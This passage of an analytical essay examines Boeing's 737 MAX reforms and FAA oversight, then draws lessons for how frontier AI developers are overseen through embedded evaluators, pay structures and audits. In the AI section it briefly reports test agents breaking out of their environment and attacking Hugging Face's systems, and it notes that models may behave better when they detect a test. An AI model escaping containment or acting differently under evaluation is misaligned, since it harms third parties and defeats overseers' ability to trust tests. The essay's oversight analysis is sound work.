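After the accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and demanded a plan to improve quality. In response, Boeing now requires new members of the door team to watch each task, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. Only employees with extra training can start a part removal in the factory's computer system. Boeing also designed a new door plug whose bolts hang from cords when workers take them out, so anyone can see that they are loose. In May 2025, it expected to start installing the new plug in 2026.

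The most important change was probably a rule that an aircraft may not move down the assembly line until its main tasks are complete, unless managers first assess the risk and plan how to deal with it. Boeing had often let aircraft move on with jobs unfinished, for workers to complete at a later position, as it did with the rivets on the Alaska Airlines aircraft. Managers now have to finish the work to meet the schedule, so the two goals compete less than before, and the rule does not depend on anyone caring more about quality.

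The FAA's limit on 737 MAX production changed incentives in a similar way. Boeing could build no more than 38 a month, so it gained nothing from rushing beyond that number, and it needed the FAA's consent to go faster. If good quality won that consent, Boeing would earn the profit on every additional aircraft, a far larger reward than 4% of an executive's bonus. But the reward goes to the company, and a supervisor in Renton benefits only if Boeing's managers pass it on.

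Boeing also appealed directly to its employees, pausing work at its airliner factories for meetings in which more than 70,000 people could discuss safety and quality. Managers learned about workers' concerns over training and part removals and used them in their risk assessments. Some reforms, like these meetings, are hard to classify as either cultural or structural.

Boeing reversed part of its outsourcing in December 2025, when it bought back Spirit AeroSystems. Spirit builds the 737's fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, in a factory that Boeing owned until 2005. Buying back a factory tends to lower return on net assets, so the purchase suggests that Boeing's leaders no longer put that ratio first. Owning Spirit would not necessarily have prevented the accident, because although the faulty rivets came from Spirit's work, the bolts went missing in Boeing's own factory.

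### The values campaign of 2025

Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in August 2024, saw Boeing's culture as the root of its problems. Early in 2025 a "culture working group" drew up five new values: safety and quality, people focus, trust, ownership and innovation. The values replaced a set of principles from Ortberg's predecessor, and each came with a description of the behaviour Boeing expected.

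He had reason to think something was wrong. Press reports that Hopkins cites described employees' feedback as "brutal". They described the results of that spring's employee survey as mixed, with middle managers and senior executives the main obstacles to change. The survey came too early to show what the new values achieved, so it is mostly evidence about the company Ortberg inherited. But its results resemble those of the 2016 survey of authorized representatives, in which senior managers also fared worse than direct bosses.

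Hopkins made two objections to the campaign. It treated Boeing's culture as the sum of its employees' personal values, when he thinks culture belongs to the organization. It also made every employee responsible for a change that only the chief executive could bring about. Since most of the new values depended on people speaking up, he proposed a reporting system that would give them a reason to:

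1. Employees report anything that concerns them, without having to decide whether it counts as an incident.
2. Each report is in writing and goes automatically to the employee's supervisor, a more senior manager and a corporate safety centre whose head reports to the chief executive.
3. The supervisor has to reply and say what he will do, and everyone who received the report also receives the reply.
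4. The safety centre assesses the risk in every report and asks the chief executive for money if a problem is expensive to fix.
5. Every three months, a panel at each site picks the most helpful report, and its author receives public thanks and $1,000 or more.
6. Boeing guarantees that it will punish neither the author nor anybody named in the report.

Hopkins took these ideas from research on *high-reliability organizations*, which use dangerous technology but have far fewer disasters than expected. Researchers found that these organizations respond strongly to weak signs of trouble. His proposal also deals with several of the expert panel's complaints. Employees could still report problems to their managers if they preferred, but the managers could no longer forget about the reports, and everyone who made one would get an answer. The prize depends on how useful a report is, so nobody could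 win it by filing hundreds of trivial ones.

The guarantee against punishment is the weakest part. A supervisor who has to reply to a report knows who wrote it, and the panel found that supervisors could retaliate through pay, assignments and furlough rankings. Such retaliation is hard to detect or prove, and a promise from the chief executive does not change that. Hopkins recognized that employees would be suspicious at first and suggested rewarding the first people to come forward, but taking pay decisions away from their supervisors would protect them better.

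A better reporting system might not have prevented the door-plug accident either, because Boeing already had dozens of reports about part removals but no quick way of acting on them. The fourth step in Hopkins's scheme might have helped, since a powerful safety centre could have demanded a simpler instruction years earlier. But this would have depended more on the centre's authority and budget than on extra reports.

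Hopkins was also somewhat hard on Ortberg. His essay does not discuss the other changes Boeing had been making since the accident, such as the new training and the rule about unfinished work. Boeing ran the values campaign alongside those reforms, which makes its overall approach more sensible than Hopkins suggested. It also means that the campaign is not a test of his claim that appeals to values seldom work by themselves.

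### The record to December 2026

In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general published a two-year audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing's factories. According to the NTSB, the auditors found weaknesses in the FAA's ability to plan inspections and to notice when the same problem recurred. In the year before the door plug lost its bolts, for instance, FAA inspectors recorded 68 possible violations at Renton, and none referred to the instruction on removing parts. The auditors wanted the FAA to evaluate Boeing's safety management system regularly. The FAA set deadlines for its improvements, the last in March 2028.

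By June 2025, the NTSB saw improvements in Boeing's and the FAA's training and processes since the accident, but board officials said both still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In October 2025, the FAA agreed to let Boeing build more 737 Max aircraft (Yamat and Funk, 2025). The monthly production limit reached 47 by the following summer.

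The FAA also gave back some of Boeing's certification powers. An *airworthiness certificate* confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, and Boeing used to issue these on the FAA's behalf. It lost that power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue all of them again, citing eight months of data that showed consistent quality.

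Having Boeing and the FAA issue airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks was a fairly good experiment. The factories and models were the same, and switching every week meant that any gradual improvement would affect both sets of results about equally. If Boeing's staff had been approving aircraft too readily to meet the schedule, they should have found fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors did. American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* reported that the FAA said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whoever issued the certificates.

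But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA would compare the results, so they had a strong reason to be strict. The comparison also covered only the final check on a finished aircraft, which can miss defects hidden behind the cabin walls. For example, the FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself when Alaska Airlines received an aircraft with four missing bolts. An airworthiness certificate also covers one aircraft, not its design, so the experiment provides very little evidence of whether Boeing's engineers would now tell the FAA about another system like MCAS.

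Boeing's record with the FAA is less encouraging. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reported that Boeing paid the fine in January 2026 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA had found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's factory in Renton and Spirit's in Wichita. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague working on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the rules.

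This undue pressure came at least two years after the 2021 reorganization, which should have reduced it. One case doesn't show how common such pressure was, and the colleague had at least made an independent judgement. But it does suggest that the people around unit members still wanted to deliver the aircraft, even after the members had moved to a new department. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a "cost of doing business". The sum was about a quarter of what Moody's once estimated Boeing earned on a single 737 MAX.

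Boeing bases its account of its progress on six measures that it chose after the accident and refined with the FAA. They include how many employees are proficient at their jobs, how many hours go into redoing work, and how many jobs are unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. According to the NTSB, Boeing says the measures have helped it carry out more targeted risk assessments and "maintain production health". This describes how Boeing uses the measures, but figures showing that rework had fallen would be more persuasive. The FAA's decision to return Boeing's powers is better evidence, because the FAA had access to the data and would have to answer for another accident.

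Boeing is again under pressure to build faster. In September 2026 Ortberg said that 737 MAX production was taking longer than planned to settle at 47 a month because the company could not make wings quickly enough (Airways Magazine, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). Boeing aims to reach 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*), about what it built before the crashes. It has also set up a new 737 assembly line, but the FAA has to complete an audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the company was days away from delivering its first 737 MAX 7, the smallest version, after a long certification (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*, 2026).

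### Why the reforms are a weak test

Boeing changed too many things at once for anyone to say which worked. Between 2019 and 2026 it altered its reporting lines, board committees, bonuses, training and factory rules, replaced its chief executive twice and bought back a major supplier. The FAA limited its production and watched it more closely during the same years. If quality improved after 2024, the improvement could be credited to a structural change, such as the rule about unfinished work, or to a change in culture under Ortberg. The expert panel's findings on the ODA unit are more useful because they concern one reform and came before Ortberg arrived.

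Close scrutiny also makes the reforms harder to judge, because people behave better when a regulator is watching. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories, its senior officials met Boeing's every week, and Boeing needed the agency's approval to increase production. Good conduct under those conditions shows that Boeing can meet the FAA's standards when it has a strong reason to, but not that it would keep doing so afterwards. The FAA still inspects the factories and monitors the company's safety management system and culture, according to AirInsight. The next few years should be more informative than the last two, because Boeing is taking back responsibility just as it tries to build more aircraft.

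Accident figures cannot soon show whether the reforms have worked. Airlines recently flew the 737 MAX about 2.5 million times in a year. At the 737 Next Generation's rate of 0.08 fatal losses per million departures, that many flights would produce an average of 0.2 fatal losses, so there is an 82% chance of a year without any. If the 737 MAX were twice as dangerous, the chance would still be 67%. Ruling out that higher rate with 95% confidence would take almost 19 million flights without a fatal loss, or about seven and a half years at that pace.

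Boeing settled the 737 MAX's basic configuration in 2013, before the reforms of 2019, so how well it builds the aircraft now is mostly a test of its factory work rather than of the changes to engineering. The reporting line to the chief engineer and the rebuilt human-factors group will get their first full test if Boeing goes ahead with the new jet it has begun to study, which would not carry passengers for years.

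Boeing could provide a better test much sooner by releasing the hours of rework on each production line. It introduced the rule about unfinished work on the 737 line and then extended it to the 767, 777 and 787, whereas the new values applied to the whole company at once. If rework decreased on each line soon after the rule took effect there, the rule would be the likely cause. If it decreased on every line in the months after Ortberg's campaign, that would be the first good evidence that an appeal to values had worked. Boeing could also ask its unit members the same questions about undue pressure that it asked in 2016 and publish the answers.

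## What the Boeing case implies for frontier AI developers

Congress obtained the e-mails that explain what went wrong with the 737 MAX only after two of the aircraft had crashed. Outsiders know much less about decisions inside frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so comparisons with Boeing rest on limited evidence about the AI companies. But people can check for several of Boeing's problems before an accident, for example by finding out who assesses a product and who can punish them for their assessment.

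### Who has compared Boeing with AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison. Its title phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite years of damage to its seals. Each safe return had made the damage look more acceptable. Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of this kind of drift: pressure to deliver forces people who urge caution to prove their case, past success is taken as evidence of safety, information stays in one part of the organization, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee. They say that AI developers have all four problems at once.

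They are partly wrong to write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns. On MCAS, the e-mails mostly show engineers asking good questions and colleagues sincerely giving them wrong answers. This fits Vaughan's theory better, because she argued that the people who approved the *Challenger* launch believed it was safe. It is also less comfortable for an AI developer, whose staff could all be honest and still be wrong about a model.

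Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use Boeing in *Unsafe at any AUC* to illustrate the effects of bad incentives. They say that targets in AI companies reward releases and growth while safety reviewers have no veto. Their table setting out this parallel names no company, so it is better treated as a list of things to check than as a finding. They are impatient with talk of AI wiping out humanity and care more about present harms, such as a healthcare algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Barkett and colleagues also make the comparison with Boeing, but they worry about AI systems that escape control, so the comparison evidently doesn't depend on which of these dangers worries people most.

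*What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, makes a shorter version of the structure-first argument. It accepts that AI executives probably mean what they say about safety, but argues that as a launch date approaches, a shortcut that people intended to take once becomes a habit and then part of the culture. The essay is partly out of date, since the guilty plea it reported never took effect.

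None of these arguments depends on the McDonnell Douglas merger. Barkett and colleagues begin their account of Boeing with the A320neo, so if they are right, a company can drift into danger without bringing in managers from another company.

### Rivalry and release dates

Competition between AI developers is easy to document, partly because their leaders complain about it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Competition also affects what the public can read about Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate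 other AI developers".

It is harder to show that rivalry has damaged a particular safety decision. The closest parallel to Boeing's countdown clocks comes from a *Washington Post* report in July 2024, in which OpenAI employees said the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but it had not cut corners. Nothing in the report is as specific as the penalty in Boeing's contract with Southwest.

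Competition can also spread a safeguard. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. The programme OpenAI announced two months later was much narrower than that promise. Competition produced the promise quickly but had less effect on the details, which fewer people read.

### Pay in company shares

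Boeing's share awards went to executives and influenced engineers mainly through their bosses. AI developers commonly give shares to researchers too, so the people who test a model can have the same incentive directly. Anthropic seems to recognize the problem, since it says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. The same logic applies to employees who assess risk, though a company can hardly expect its staff to be as detached as outsiders.

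Companies can also use employees' shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed the company to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said the company had never used the provision and would remove it, but the threat could still have kept people quiet.

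None of this shows that owning shares has led an AI researcher to overlook a danger. The research linking stock options to product recalls was about chief executives in other industries.

### Who can stop a release

In September 2024, OpenAI said that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee launches of major models and could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy left the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. At least on paper, the claim that safety reviewers have no veto fits Anthropic's 2024 policy better than OpenAI's, since one of Anthropic's two decision-makers also had to run the business.

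A safety committee needs information as well as authority. At Boeing, Michael Teal approved the MCAS redesign without being adequately informed about it. OpenAI has made one useful provision against this problem. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory assessing some of OpenAI's tests, will give the company's Safety and Security Committee its full findings, including anything OpenAI may cut from the public version. The committee should then know at least as much as the managers who want to launch.

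### Staff who report problems

AI researchers have criticized their employers in public far more readily than Boeing's engineers did before the crashes. Barkett and colleagues list several who left frontier developers between 2024 and 2026, one of whom testified to the Senate. Former employees are a biased sample, as they were at Boeing, and their willingness to speak after leaving is weak evidence that current employees feel able to.

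In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they later said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise about outside evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two groups investigating an incident that July, in which AI agents OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dismissals don't prove retaliation, but they may still discourage colleagues from raising concerns.

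The rules for talking to outsiders are easier to judge. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company finding out. Boeing's employees faced a similar problem when their own supervisors investigated their reports. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

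Nobody has published a survey of AI developers' staff like the one Boeing gave its authorized representatives in 2016, though its questions would need very little rewriting.

### Developers' assessments of their own models

Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its own models and has asked METR to review them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because better evidence had appeared since. Boeing's analysis of MCAS also depended on an assumption that its evidence did not support, but the difference is that an outsider examined Anthropic's reasoning and published the faults.

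The next report, in August, raised a subtler problem, which concerned the wording of its public version. There, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less sure. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible in roughly the same way as Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to speed trim. It was accurate, but it left readers less worried than the details would have.

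But Anthropic had shown METR the details. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The FAA's specialists never had equivalent information about MCAS, so they could not have published such a disagreement.

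### Embedded evaluators and Boeing's ODA unit

Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers' safety policies to Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the system under which Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA. The comparison fits a developer that tests its own models. *Embedded evaluators* are closer to the reverse of Boeing's ODA unit, because they are outsiders who work inside a developer.

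| | Boeing's ODA unit | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| Scale | Over 1,000 people, permanent | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| What they see | The design and test data they assess | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, with set exceptions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
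| Power to approve or refuse | Yes, for the FAA | None | None | None |
| Public reports | None | Yes, with cuts in agreed categories | Two, with cuts of confidential information | One, with cuts and nothing on internal-only models |

Boeing's unit members have real authority but depend on Boeing for their pay. The AI evaluators have no authority, but someone else pays them, so a developer cannot cut a METR employee's salary or put her first in line for a layoff, as Boeing's managers could with unit members. The developer could still decline to renew the whole arrangement, which gives an organization that needs access to do its work a reason to avoid offending it.

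METR's access is fairly generous. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators company hardware, workspace and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators also work with its competitors. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can demand cuts in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may then tell readers what access it had.

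OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain its limitations as essential to the deal. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says OpenAI cannot demand cuts to Apollo's reports simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

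Under that rule, the June 2016 exchanges about MCAS might never have come out. An engineer could have told an assessor that he had asked what would happen if the sensor failed. But if Boeing had declined to confirm this, the assessor could have reported only that Boeing had declined to confirm something. That report would still have been a warning, but few airlines would have acted on it.

Outside researchers doubt that the access is enough. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought the restrictions could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. In NPR's report, Nightingale's founder complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen, and its *Our first phase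 of embedded assessments* calls the assessments pilots. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, which makes that answer more credible. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise but is glad that it let outside assessors in voluntarily.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible when the problem is a security hole that criminals could use. But a developer could also use the time to put off telling anyone, as Boeing did with its missing sensor alert. A fixed deadline, after which the assessor publishes regardless, would give the developer time to repair the fault without letting it delay publication indefinitely.

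There is no settled way to pay the outside assessors of AI models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations but has said the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or a government. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A developer could also buy a private assessor, which Boeing could not do with the FAA. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly declined.

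Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client could not legally audit it. Anthropic can also revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors act for the state and can make a bank change its behaviour.

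Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but too dismissive of the information METR provides, which can make it harder for the company to make mistakes without outsiders noticing. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because the safeguards were good. A captured evaluator would probably have written a more favorable assessment.

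An evaluator with deeper access sees more secrets and has more to leave out of its reports, so readers must increasingly take its word. METR's own publications illustrate this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and omitted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from noted exceptions. By November, METR had seen much more of Anthropic but could publish far less of the evidence that had persuaded it. The two reports covered different subjects, and research speed is an especially sensitive one, so deeper access may not explain the whole difference.

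### Audits by promise and by law

In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement was part of carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. This order is awkward because auditors normally need to know which standards a company must meet.

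Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Gyges worries most that a developer can end an audit arrangement by letting a contract lapse, and a legal duty solves that problem. The duty does not ensure that auditors will understand what they audit. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing and still did not understand MCAS. METR has almost the opposite problem, because it has access but lacks legal authority, and an Illinois auditor will need both.

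### Differences between aircraft and AI

Investigators could check MCAS against the FAA's guidance on single failures and find that it fell short. AI developers largely write their own thresholds, so Anthropic and METR can disagree about whether the same model has crossed one. An agreed standard would help but would not guarantee safety, since Boeing passed most of the FAA's tests and the aircraft was still dangerous.

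An aircraft also becomes dangerous to the public at a fairly clear moment, when it begins to fly, whereas a company may use an AI model internally for months before selling it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If Apollo is right, a certificate at release would come too late, and Transluce's agreement not to publish anything about internal-only models covers part of the period that matters most.

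Barkett and colleagues think AI failures will be harder to trace than mechanical ones, because nobody can inspect a model's faults the way an engineer can inspect a worn seal. This may be too pessimistic, since a developer can keep records of what a model did, read its written reasoning and run the same test a thousand times, whereas Boeing could not repeat the Lion Air flight. The larger difficulty is that a model, unlike an angle-of-attack sensor, may behave better when it detects a test.

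Founders still run OpenAI and Anthropic, while Boeing's founder had left decades before the company developed MCAS. According to Edgar Schein's theory, these founders are still instilling the assumptions that later employees will take for granted. That is encouraging if the founders' concern about safety is genuine. But nobody has yet seen how either company would behave under a successor who is responsible for its share price but doesn't share that concern.

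Some frontier AI developers also have unusual ownership. A nonprofit foundation's board oversees safety at OpenAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated mission against profit, and a trust it set up can choose some of those directors. These arrangements could protect a decision to delay a model, but Airbus is a reason for caution, since it faced bribery cases despite being partly owned by governments. Google and Meta have no such arrangement and look more like Boeing, with shareholders who expect regular profits.

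Finally, AI researchers can change employers more easily than an airliner engineer in Seattle could, so they have less to fear from an angry manager. But if the worried employees keep leaving, those who stay will be less worried on average, and the company's culture will shift even if nobody changes their mind.

### What each reading would advise

On the culture-first reading, a developer should take most care over whom it promotes and what those people assume. Barkett and colleagues would train staff to treat past releases as precedent rather than proof, and to require separate evidence of safety for each new model. Kroll and colleagues would recruit people who are good at imagining disasters. They warn, however, that a company cannot simply install a culture, and that experiments have found an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is an exercise.

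The structure-first reading leads to more specific advice. The people who assess a model should not report to the people who want to launch it, and their pay should not rise with a launch or the share price. Someone outside the launch team should be able to block a launch. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a company record every safety objection and answer it in writing. Boeing's incomplete reform of its ODA unit suggests that a company that changes who has authority over its assessors must also change who controls their pay. Employees also need a way to reach an outside evaluator without going through the company.

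Kroll and colleagues come close to combining the two. They think a culture can make objecting acceptable, but that an objection changes the outcome only if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive.

Either kind of reform will be hard for a company to sustain alone. Customers could leave an AI developer that spent an extra three months on tests, as American Airlines nearly left Boeing. Anthropic says every frontier developer should give outside evaluators access, which would be good for safety and would also serve Anthropic's interests.

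Outsiders could check several of these points without seeing any trade secrets:

- An independent body could ask staff every year whether they have felt pressure to approve something, whether it came from beyond their own managers, and whether they fear reporting it.
- Evaluators could publish how many of their requests for access a developer refused, as Transluce plans to.
- Developers could disclose how much of their safety staff's pay is in shares and whether any bonus depends on a release date.
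- Boards could report each time somebody formally objected to a release, what the company did, and whether that person still works there a year later.

Barkett and colleagues propose another test, using the safety policies that developers publish and revise. A company that is learning should revise its policies after new evidence about safety, while one that is drifting should loosen them after its rivals' launches. The idea is good, but the dates of revisions aren't enough to tell the two apart. If competitors release a major model every 30 days, any revision will fall within 15 days of a launch. Researchers would also have to compare what each revision changed with the reason the company gave, and check whether the rules it loosened would otherwise have blocked its own next model.

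METR may soon provide a better comparison, because it is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI on different terms. At OpenAI it will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the systems that monitor models for bad behaviour. If it finds more problems at Anthropic, that may be because Anthropic let it see more. Readers who judged the companies by the number of faults in each report would then punish the more open one and give both a reason to restrict access.
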